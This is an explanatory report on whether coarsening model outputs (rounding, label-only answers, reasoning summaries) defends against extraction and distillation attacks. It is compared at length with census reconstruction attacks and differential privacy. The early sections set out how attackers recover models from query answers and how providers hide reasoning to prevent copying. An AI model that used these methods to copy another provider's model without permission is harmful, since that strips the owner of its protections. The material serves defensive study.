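# Limits of output coarsening as a defense against model extraction and distillation

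## What is output coarsening, and what is it meant to prevent?

Output coarsening means returning a less detailed version of a correct answer, such as a rounded number instead of an exact one or a summary instead of a full explanation. Statistical agencies use it when they publish figures about people who answered in confidence. Companies that sell access to AI models use it too, partly to make those models harder to copy. Their customers don't receive the model itself, but send it inputs (queries) through an interface (an API) and get back whatever part of its output the company chooses to return. Anyone who collects enough of these answers can try to build a copy of the model from them, and coarsening reduces the information each answer provides for doing so.

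### What a model computes and what it returns

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object. It ends its calculation with one raw number per class, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that normally equals 1. The company can return both the logits and the probabilities, the probabilities alone, or only the name of the most likely class.

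A language model works as a classifier that runs repeatedly, with tokens (words or pieces of words) as its classes. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, so it produces a complete set of scores for every token a customer reads. Interfaces that show these scores usually give them as log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which works through the problem step by step before the final answer and which the customer may or may not see.

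The scores matter because they contain much more information than the answer alone. Rich Caruana and collaborators showed that a small model can learn what a large group of models has learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and called it distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In their example, a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance that it is a carrot.

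Suppose the teacher gives the photograph 0.9731 for BMW, 0.0262 for Audi, 0.00069 for garbage truck and 0.00001 for carrot. A student that trains on the full scores minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's, so all four scores affect its training. If the student gets only the label, $p$ is 1 for BMW and 0 for everything else, the sum reduces to $-\log q_{\text{BMW}}$, and the student learns nothing from the photograph about which wrong answers are more plausible. Very small probabilities hardly change the sum even when the student has them, which is why Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature $T$. At $T=4$ the same four scores become roughly 0.62, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03, so the difference between truck and carrot has a noticeable effect on training.

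In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a large network made 67 test errors on images of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's softened scores. When trained this way on images that included no 3s, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after one correction to its general bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's scores on other digits.

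Distilling a language model typically requires no scores, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher write responses and trains the student on the pairs. Reasoning traces are especially useful because the student sees how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Distillation is not improper in itself, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. A distillation attack is distillation without the permission of the model's owner.

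### Three things an attacker might want

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or its input-output behaviour by querying it. Distillation is one method of doing this, so the two terms overlap but are not interchangeable. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies attackers by how precise a copy they want. This distinction matters throughout this report because coarser outputs can seriously hinder some attackers and only slightly hinder others.

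The most ambitious attacker wants the model's exact parameters. For the usual kinds of neural network, these can't be recovered from answers alone, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, multiplying the parameters going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing those going out by the same number changes nothing observable. The realistic goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

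Simple models can be very easy to extract. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on logistic regression, which multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a confidence score. An attacker who sees the exact score can undo the conversion, so each query gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, the weights and the constant. After $d+1$ queries, the attacker has enough equations to solve for all of them.

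The weights of large neural networks are much harder to recover. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks, but their method assumed access to raw logits at 64-bit precision, and they proved that some networks would take an exponential number of queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but think partial recovery of key components is a real risk.

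A second attacker wants a copy that behaves like the original on most inputs, mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues call this similarity fidelity. It is useful to someone who plans to attack the original and wants a private replica to practise on. Training on the original's answers achieves it only partly. In one of their experiments, a copy trained on the original's own training images agreed with it on only 93.4% of the test images and about 60% of random inputs. Some of a model's errors come from chance events in its training, which differ from run to run.

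The third attacker only wants a student that is good at the task. This is the usual aim of a distillation attack, and it needs the least information from the teacher. The student does not have to reproduce the teacher's errors, and is better off without them. It has to learn how to do the task correctly, and it can learn much of that from public data and models that anyone can download, using the teacher to fill in the gaps.

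In an attack by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker had about 73,000 unlabelled photographs of house numbers and queried the teacher on 250 of them. The student classified 95.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.4% for the teacher. So coarsening can only withhold what the attacker must get from the teacher, and in this attack that may be rather little.

### Ways of coarsening an answer

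Jagielski and colleagues list what a model's interface may reveal, from only the label up to the raw logits, and expect an attacker to do better with each step up. Coarsening means revealing less by moving down that list. There are also other ways to coarsen text and reasoning. The first three examples below reuse the BMW photograph.

- Rounding: the interface returns 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.00. The truck and the carrot have become equal, and no change of temperature will separate them again.
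- Showing only the top few probabilities: the customer sees BMW at 0.9731, Audi at 0.0262 and nothing else. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for developers, describes an interface that showed at most the five likeliest tokens at each position.
- Labels only: the interface returns the word "BMW". The counterpart for a language model is text without log-probabilities.
- Truncation: the response stops after a fixed length. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested caps of 512 and 1,024 tokens on a model that could otherwise write 4,096.
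- Reasoning summaries: the customer sees a short account in place of the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, has the example of a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary consists of the name of the method, three lines of division and the result, 21.
- Withheld reasoning: the customer gets the answer alone. Jiang's example is a maths problem for which the interface returns "42" without the derivation.

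How much a summary hides depends on the problem. The summary of the common divisor problem reveals the whole method, because the method had hardly any other steps. A summary of a long proof or a day's programming presumably leaves out much more.

The large providers now routinely coarsen the reasoning they return. Anthropic's interface has no setting that returns the raw trace, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty reasoning field by default. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but offers an optional summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Libon and colleagues note that log-probabilities were widely available early on, but that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

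Providers coarsen reasoning to reduce delay as well as to limit copying. An empty reasoning field lets the visible answer start sooner, and Libon and colleagues point out that providers use summaries for both purposes. At least Anthropic and OpenAI charge customers for the full reasoning whether they omit it or summarize it.

### Perturbation, refusal and limits on access

Output perturbation means deliberately altering an answer or adding noise to it. Jiang tested having a second model paraphrase every response and replacing between 5% and 30% of responses with plausible wrong ones. Jiang classifies truncation and withheld reasoning separately from perturbation, as "information throttling", whereas Libon and colleagues count reasoning summaries as perturbation.

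Output coarsening gives the customer a true answer with less detail, whereas other defenses alter the answer. A rounded score of 0.97 means that the exact score lies between 0.965 and 0.975. Both customers and attackers can rely on that range, and an attacker can combine it with what other answers guarantee. A score with random noise added gives neither of them such a guarantee. Reasoning summaries are an imperfect example of coarsening. At Anthropic, a different model writes them, and they can be inaccurate as well as less detailed.

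Refusal withholds the answer entirely. For example, Anthropic's interface may refuse a request that tries to get the model to reveal its internal reasoning in its reply. Access limits apply to the customer instead of the answer, and include query caps, identity checks, monitoring for coordinated accounts, and terms of service that a company can enforce in court. These measures require a way to tell suspicious customers from ordinary ones. Coarsening does not, which is a large part of its appeal, but it also means that honest customers get coarse answers.

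In practice, providers combine these measures. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company returns reasoning to developers in encrypted form to prevent distillation and now restricts how they may reuse it. These restrictions require some developers with legitimate uses to change their software.

### The comparison with official statistics

Statistical agencies have faced a version of this problem for much longer. They use the term disclosure avoidance for methods that protect individual records in published figures. The Census Bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* defines a disclosure as a release that reveals information about a particular survey unit or "permits deduction" of it. The second half of that definition makes the comparison useful, because an agency can publish tables that contain nobody's record and still reveal enough for someone to work out the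 records, as researchers have done with census tables.

PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, an online tool from a population research organisation, lists the forms of coarsening the agencies use: rounding values, merging small areas into larger ones, and giving ranges instead of exact counts. According to PRB, agencies have generally used these methods alongside other techniques and not as their main protection.

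That changed on June 4, 2026, when the US Commerce Department banned noise infusion, which adds random changes to figures before publication, and made coarsening the preferred method. The ban covers noise that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical privacy standard. The loss of detail affects ordinary users of statistics. Carolina Demography (2026) notes that noise had enabled the Census Bureau to publish more about small places and populations, and *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) warns of harm to health policy research.

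| | Statistical agency | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The records of individual people and businesses | The parameters, the reasoning traces, and the skill that training produced |
| What is released | Tables of counts and totals, the same for everybody | Answers to whatever each customer asks |
| Who combines the releases | Anyone who downloads the tables | Anyone with enough queries, sometimes spread over many accounts |
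| Which honest users need the detail | Planners, demographers and health researchers, above all for small areas | Developers who need confidence scores, or who read the reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong |

The comparison between published tables and model scores needs testing, and it probably holds better for some attackers than for others. It looks closest for an attacker who wants the model's exact parameters. Published tables constrain the unknown records, precise scores constrain the unknown parameters, and in both cases enough constraints can leave only one solution.

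The comparison with a statistical agency that coarsens its published tables looks weakest when the attacker only wants to train a good student model. A correct answer to a hard problem is already training material, whereas a table of counts is not anyone's record. A provider that coarsened its answers until they were useless for training would have little left to sell. The attacker also chooses the questions a provider answers, while an agency decides for itself what to publish. The provider does have one advantage, because an agency fails if it exposes a single person, but a few leaked answers do a provider almost no harm. A defense that only makes copying slow or expensive may therefore still be worth having.

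How well coarsening works has become a pressing question in 2026 because companies and government both rely on it. In February Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of harvesting Claude's answers on an industrial scale. Hiding or summarising reasoning is one of the main ways Anthropic and its competitors protect their models. If coarsening is weaker than it seems, American population statistics and the most capable AI models are both more exposed than its users think.

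## How were individual records recovered from published census tables?

The 2010 US census is the best-studied case of coarse figures that determined the exact records behind them. The Census Bureau collected every resident's sex, age, race, Hispanic origin and relationship to the householder. The law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent, but the Bureau published tables for areas as small as a census block, the smallest unit on its maps. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one.

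### What protected the answers

The Bureau relied mainly on coarsening and swapping. Its tables counted people by place and, for blocks, grouped most ages into ranges such as 25 to 29. Before making any table, the Bureau took a sample of households, paired each with a similar household nearby, and exchanged their locations. Swapping is a form of perturbation, but the Bureau made every table from the same swapped file, so the tables were exactly consistent with one another.

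Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, explain that the Census Bureau assumed tables were safer than individual records. Its sample of anonymous records included only a tenth of the population and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, while the tables covered everybody and had no minimum population. Three tables are enough to work out that the only resident of one block in Yankton, South Dakota, was a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29.

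The Bureau also published at least 7.7 billion figures, or 25 for every person in the country, according to *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*, a talk Abowd (2018) gave as the Bureau's chief scientist. The later paper gives a total above 150 billion, although many of those figures can be calculated from others. The census had recorded only six facts about each person, including where they lived.

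### A block of seven people

Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, invented a block with seven residents to demonstrate the danger. Their fictional agency withholds any figure that describes only one or two people, and publishes the rest:

| Group | Count | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
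| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
| Black and male, white and male, white and female, single adults | withheld | withheld | withheld |

The three males have a mean age of 44, so their ages add up to 132. Their median age is 30, so one of them is 30 and the other two ages add up to 102. Assuming none is under one, the youngest can be any age from 1 to 30, and his age determines the oldest's. Garfinkel and colleagues count 317,750 possible sets of ages for three people, and the mean and median reduce these to 30.

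The table also contains two averages over groups that differ by one person. The four Black residents have a mean age of 48.5, so their ages add up to 194. Three of them are female, with a mean age of 36.7. Ages are whole numbers, so the women's total must be 110, the only whole number that gives a mean of 36.7 after rounding. Subtracting 110 from 194 gives 84, the age of the one Black man. The agency had withheld his row because it described a single person. Privacy researchers call this subtraction differencing, and rounding the mean did not prevent it.

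Only one of the 30 possible sets of male ages includes 84, so the males are 18, 30 and 84. The 18-year-old and the 30-year-old must be white, since there is only one Black man. The three white residents' ages add up to 72, so the third is 24, and she is female.

That leaves two unknown ages, those of the youngest and oldest Black females. The middle one is 36, so the other two ages add up to 74. The median for all four females is 30, halfway between 24 and 36, so the youngest is no older than 24. The median for the four Black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and 66, so the oldest Black female is 66 and the youngest is 8. Marital status can be worked out too. The six adults' ages add up to 258 and the married adults' ages to 216, a difference of 42. The unmarried adults are therefore the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old, the only two adults whose ages add up to 42.

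Garfinkel and colleagues gave the same constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. It took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and found no other solution. Withholding more rows adds only limited protection. If the row for Black females is also withheld, only two blocks are possible. Without the two rows for males and females, there are eight, but the same four people appear in all of them.

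### Too many answers, each too accurate

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, had already proved a general version of this. Suppose each of $n$ people has a secret $b_i$, which is 0 or 1. A query picks a group $q$ and asks how many people in it have a 1. The answer $a_q$ may be wrong, but only by up to $E$:

$$\left|\,a_q - \sum_{i \in q} b_i\,\right| \le E$$

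Suppose each of $n$ people has a secret that is 0 or 1, and an attacker gets the number of 1s in each of the $2^n$ possible groups, accurate to within $E$. Any list of secrets that fits these answers is wrong about at most $4E$ people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. If a list is wrong about more than $4E$ people, it must have either more than $2E$ 0s that should be 1s or more than $2E$ 1s that should be 0s. One of the queries asks about exactly those people. The list's count for that group differs from the true count by more than $2E$, so they can't both be within $E$ of the answer, and the attacker would have rejected the list. If the errors are at most 5% of $n$, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

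Asking $2^n$ questions is feasible only when $n$ is tiny. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to $n$, and uses linear programming to find values that fit the answers. The number of people it gets wrong is at most proportional to $E^2$, so it succeeds when $E$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people.

The proof doesn't require random errors, so the result applies to coarsening too. Rounding every count to the nearest ten creates errors of at most 5, far below 100. Rounding would therefore do little to protect 10,000 people against an attacker who asks enough varied questions.

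Errors large enough to stop reconstruction may still not protect people. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agency that computes all its statistics from a random half of the records. Nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the statistics could expose everyone in the half that the agency used. The result also depends on the queries, since some families, such as simple histograms, don't allow this kind of reconstruction.

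Diffix, a commercial product from the startup Aircloak, offered a test against a working defense. It let analysts ask statistical questions about a private database. Without protection, such a system is open to differencing, in which an analyst learns whether a client has a certain loan status by counting the clients who have it, then repeating the count without that client. Diffix therefore rejected many kinds of question, withheld answers about small groups, and added noise that grew with the number of conditions in a question.

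*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), a companion article by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, describes two attacks from Aircloak's bug bounty, which offered prizes for finding weaknesses. In the first, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim found a way to select an almost random half of the records using very few conditions, which kept the noise small. They recovered the loan status of 455 clients without error. Aircloak tightened its restrictions, but in 2020 three other researchers got around them and recovered, with over 95% accuracy, how passengers had paid for taxi rides. Aircloak then tightened the restrictions again.

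Unlike analysts using Diffix or customers of an AI model, readers of census tables can't choose their own questions, which ought to make reconstruction harder. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy methods, describes the Census Bureau's attack on its own data as the only documented case of linear reconstruction succeeding against real statistics fixed in advance.

### The attack on the 2010 census

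Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct five variables: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). The unknowns are the number of people on each block with each of the 28,980 possible combinations of sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each published figure is the sum of some of these unknowns. A zero is especially useful to an attacker because it rules out many combinations at once. A solver then looks for whole numbers that match every figure.

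Together, two of the tables give the exact number of males and females on each block in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and ranges after that. Every reconstruction therefore gets sex and age group right, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about race and ethnicity.

The team then used the solver to find the most that two reconstructions of the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, they can't differ at all, so the reconstructed records must be identical to those in the Bureau's swapped file. An attacker can verify this using only public data. Nationally, no reconstruction that fits the tables can be wrong about more than 20.1% of records. An earlier version of the attack used 32 tables and established certainty for only 82.9 million people, so two extra tables exposed another 14.3 million.

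"Exact" here means that records match the file after swapping when ages are grouped. When the team compared the reconstruction with the original, unswapped answers, 91.9% of records agreed by age group, but only 46.6% agreed by single year of age.

The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases containing names, addresses and birth dates. The simulated attacker could then assign a race and ethnicity to 166 million named people, and 68 million (41%) of these assignments were correct. The commercial data often listed the wrong address or age. Using the census's own information on identity, block, sex and age instead, the attacker made 268 million assignments and got 78% right.

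### Were the matches just luck?

The strongest early criticism was that the Bureau hadn't compared its results with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) made this criticism in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, responding to an earlier version of the work in which 46% of reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. When they also assumed that everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity, they estimated a match rate of 40.9% on all characteristics, not much worse than the Bureau's 46%.

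The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only one reconstructed record, whereas the simulation let any number of guesses match the same resident. The results for small blocks are also hard to explain by chance. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses got age and sex right in 2.6% of cases, while the Bureau's reconstruction matched on every attribute in just over 20%.

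Guessing only race and ethnicity is a tougher benchmark. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, predicted that each person belonged to the majority group on their block, and called this a "simple inference non-attack" because census data are supposed to allow it. The Bureau's later national totals support him, since always guessing the most common race and ethnicity was right more often than the reconstruction with the commercial data.

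Other critics questioned whether the attack had identified anyone. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, warn against using the quality of a reconstruction to measure the risk that someone will recognise a person in it. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, calculate that only 17.4% of Americans are unique on their block by sex and age group (the Bureau's figure, using exact ages, is 44%). For everyone else, the link between a name and a record is arbitrary. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block, an attacker can assign their names to the ten records in any order, and the Bureau's method will confirm all ten matches.

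Muralidhar and Ruggles also argue that reconstruction is mostly looking up tables and subtracting, without a solver. The tables for one Manhattan block list 44 white women aged 22 to 24, of whom 43 are not Hispanic, so the remaining woman is Hispanic. They say this arithmetic works for over 90% of the population, and infer that the Bureau probably knew about it in 2010 and judged the risk of identification to be small. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that new technology created the problem, but it doesn't show that the tables were safe. If anything, such a simple method makes the attack easier to carry out.

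Abowd and colleagues answered the critics by asking what an attacker learns only because a person took part in the census. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identify as white, so a guess that a particular resident is white will probably be right whether or not she filled in the form. The team therefore looked at people who differed from the most common combination of race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person on the block of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with only one possible reconstruction. About 3.4 million people met all three conditions. The table shows the percentage of each method's guesses that were correct.

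| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Unusual residents, commercial data | Unusual residents, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Guess the block's most common type | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

With accurate data, the attacker made guesses about 2.4 million of the unusual residents, and 2.3 million of those guesses were correct. Neither chance nor arbitrary links can explain this, because each of these people was unique on their block. More swapping would not have solved the problem. When the team simulated swapping half of all homes, the attacker was still correct about 78% of the time for these residents, compared with 22% under the system based on differential privacy that the Bureau used in 2020.

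This evidence concerns only about 1% of the population, but confidentiality is supposed to protect people who stand out. The critics haven't accepted the test. In a letter about another Bureau paper with the same reasoning, Muralidhar, Ruggles and two co-authors object that such a comparison doesn't measure the risk to census respondents.

Researchers also disagree about the harm from reconstruction. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers from the decennial census. Ruggles and Van Riper add that census answers aren't very sensitive and that much of the information is already available from public sources. Jarmin and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, reply for the Bureau that what people consider sensitive depends on context,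 so an agency can't ignore answers that look harmless. Abowd and colleagues point to other published tables on topics such as same-sex couples and adopted children. But nobody has published a reconstruction of family relationships, and Muralidhar and Ruggles expect the tables would often allow many different solutions.

An attacker would also need accurate information about the target, but that is a weak safeguard. In *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*, the privacy blogger Ted notes that a business could run the attack on its own employees or customers, whose details it already has.

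It remains uncertain how much harm the 2010 tables could have done. The two sides disagree much less about whether someone can turn the tables back into records, since the critics did it themselves using subtraction.

### Why coarsening failed

Coarsening can prevent reconstruction if it removes enough detail. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that traditional methods can prevent it, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters even more than the method. Garfinkel (2023), in *Comment to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer*, replied that the older methods were not an option for the 2020 census. The disagreement is partly about how much useful data would be lost. Abowd and colleagues accept that the Bureau could have applied its strict rules for samples of records to its tables, but this would have meant withholding most block-level data, which states use to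 draw voting districts.

The 2010 tables were vulnerable mainly because their figures were exact totals from the swapped file. An attacker could treat each total as an equation, and a zero as proof that nobody of that kind lived there. The tables also overlapped. The same person was counted in one table by age, another by race and a third by both, so each table narrowed the possibilities left by the others. Age ranges hid little when another table gave single years of age for everyone under 20.

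The Bureau computed all the tables from one file, so the equations never contradicted each other. If a block's equations had only one solution, an attacker could therefore be sure that it was correct, at least for the swapped file. Swapping left the equations consistent because the Bureau did it before computing the tables. Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that agencies had to either publish far less or add noise.

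## What did differential privacy change, and why did the US government return to coarsening?

The attack on the 2010 tables showed the Census Bureau that it had no way to measure how much its tables revealed in combination. Differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes, and these limits add up across publications. The Bureau used it for the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned differential privacy and every other method that relies on noise.

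### One person's effect on the result

Two databases are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record, such as a census file that includes a particular woman and the same file without her. A publication method $M$ satisfies differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At zero, the results must be equally likely with or without the woman's record, or anyone else's, so the agency can publish nothing informative. As epsilon rises, her record can affect the results more. The limit on this effect holds whatever else an attacker knows, but the attacker can still make guesses based on facts about groups, as in the Lincoln County example.

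Rounding can't meet this definition. Suppose a group has 14 members, or 15 if it includes one particular man. Rounded to the nearest ten, the count is 10 without him and 20 with him, so an attacker who knows the other 14 learns for certain whether he is a member. With random noise, either true count could have produced any published figure.

Suppose an attacker knows two Hispanic residents of a block and thinks it equally likely that a third person there is Hispanic or not. The true count is 3. The agency adds a random whole number $x$, drawn from a distribution described by Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*:

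$$\Pr[x] = \frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\,e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$$

| | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the published count is exactly right | 46% | 5% |
| Chance that it is within 2 of the truth | 93% | 22% |
| Average error, in people | 0.85 | 10 |
| Chance of publishing "3" if the true count were 2 | 17% | 4.5% |
| Attacker's confidence that the third person is Hispanic, after seeing "3" | 73% | 52% |

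At an epsilon of 1, the count is still useful, and an attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to 73%. At 0.1, the attacker learns almost nothing, but the count is also nearly useless to everyone else.

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as one record. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken (III)*, give the example of a social media platform that protects each message instead of each sender. Its epsilon could look small even though someone who sends many messages a day remains badly exposed.

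### Adding up the losses

An attacker who sees two results with independent noise can combine them. The two ratios multiply, and $e^{\varepsilon_1}\cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$, so the budgets add:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

This is basic composition. An agency that divides a budget of 1 equally among ten overlapping tables has 0.1 for each, and the average error in the example rises from less than one person to ten. The agency has to divide the budget because the tables overlap. Bach points out that a single table that sorts people into separate age groups uses its budget only once, because each person appears in just one group.

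Basic composition assumes that every result leaks as much as it can, and always in the same direction. That is unlikely over many releases. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter rule in 2010, advanced composition, which adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. For $k$ releases with the same $\varepsilon$, the total is then

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

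For 10,000 releases with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 each and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the total $\varepsilon$ is 100 under basic composition and about 6.3 under advanced composition. When each $\varepsilon$ is small, the advanced composition total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. Coarsening has no equivalent rule, so an agency that rounds two tables can't calculate what they reveal together from what each reveals alone.

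### The 2020 census

The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm counts people in detailed categories at every geographic level from the nation to the block, and adds random noise to the counts. It then works down from the nation, choosing non-negative whole numbers that fit the noisy counts as closely as possible and add up to the numbers already chosen for the level above. It turns these numbers into a list of artificial records, which the Bureau uses to make its main tables. Tables and records therefore have the same protection, which was not true in 2010.

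State populations stayed exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. The number of housing units on each block also stayed exact. Almost everything else contained noise, including the number of people living on a block, which swapping had not changed.

In June 2021 the Census Bureau set the privacy-loss budget at 19.61 for the redistricting tables, which cover race, Hispanic origin and voting-age population. Of this, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Later tables used additional budget. A Census Bureau (2023) fact sheet explained that making some figures more accurate required adding more noise to others, so much of the work was deciding which figures mattered most.

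The noise doesn't grow with the size of a place, so an error of three people that would be serious on a block of ten is trivial in a county of 50,000. For redistricting, the Bureau's stated target was that in areas of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share should be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95% of the time. It advised users to combine blocks instead of relying on individual ones.

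In a test of the new system on 2010 data, Abowd and colleagues compared its artificial records with the real answers on sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The system altered small places much more. On blocks with fewer than ten people, 8% of records matched, compared with 77% on blocks with 1,000 or more. The published totals were closer to the truth than these percentages suggest, since a total can be right even when the individual records aren't.

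### Why not swap more, or publish less?

The Bureau could instead have strengthened its old methods. Abowd and colleagues applied these alternatives to the 2010 data and ran the same reconstruction attack on the results. The table covers the same 3.4 million unusual residents and again assumes an attacker with accurate data.

| Method | Correct inferences | Share of attempts that were correct | Accuracy of the tables |
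|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 system | 2.30 million | 95% | The benchmark |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.11 million | 97% | Similar to 2010 |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 1.57 million | 78% | Far worse than the 2020 system on most statistics |
| 2020 system | 0.15 million | 22% | Adequate for redistricting, according to the Bureau |

Guessing in proportion to the block's racial mix would have been right about 20% of the time, so the attack on the 2020 system did hardly better than guessing. Swapping 5% of homes protected less than the 2010 system because the experiment didn't concentrate its swaps on the smallest blocks, as the real swapping presumably had. Swapping 50% still protected too little, and it also made the tables too inaccurate to use.

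Suppression, by contrast, failed because it would have removed too much data. Abowd and colleagues adapted the rules from the 1980 census, when the Bureau withheld figures about small groups. The adapted rules would have blanked up to 83.8% of the cells in the redistricting tables and removed up to 87.7% of those tables at block level. States need the block-level tables because new districts must have nearly equal populations and comply with the Voting Rights Act, and nobody knows where their boundaries will run when the Bureau publishes the data. The protection would still have been incomplete, because the 1980 rules didn't require the Bureau to withhold the further cells needed to stop an attacker from recovering a blank by subtraction.

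People who had designed or defended the 2020 system ran these tests, which cover only two swapping rates and one old set of suppression rules. A better-targeted swap might have done somewhat better. Bailie and colleagues show that a kind of swapping similar to the Bureau's can satisfy a version of differential privacy, if the definition treats the totals that swapping leaves exact as public. But the reconstruction relied on exact totals, so their result gives little reassurance against it.

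### What users lost

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the aim of the new system but found that it had delayed data, reduced what the Bureau published and made some of it worse. The main file of demographic data came out in May 2023, while the equivalent for the 2010 census came out in the summer of 2011. The new file had 36 tables for blocks, down from 73. For detailed racial and ethnic groups, the Bureau published two tables on age and sex and planned two more on households, while the 2010 file had 61 tables for census tracts. So the 2020 system coarsened the data heavily as well as adding noise.

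The Academies blamed the delays mainly on the Bureau's decision to adopt an untested method late in planning, with no backup. They were criticizing how the Bureau introduced the method, so a second attempt could presumably go better.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. In 2022 a committee of state demographers complained to the Bureau about strange results in small places and signs of bias between rural and urban areas, and between more and less diverse ones. Such bias can arise unintentionally because the system doesn't publish negative counts. Noise can add people to an empty category but can't remove them, so empty categories tend to gain people. The totals must still add up, so larger categories tend to lose them. The demographers also wanted better guidance on explaining the errors, and the Bureau warned against using the redistricting file to calculate the average number of people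 per home.

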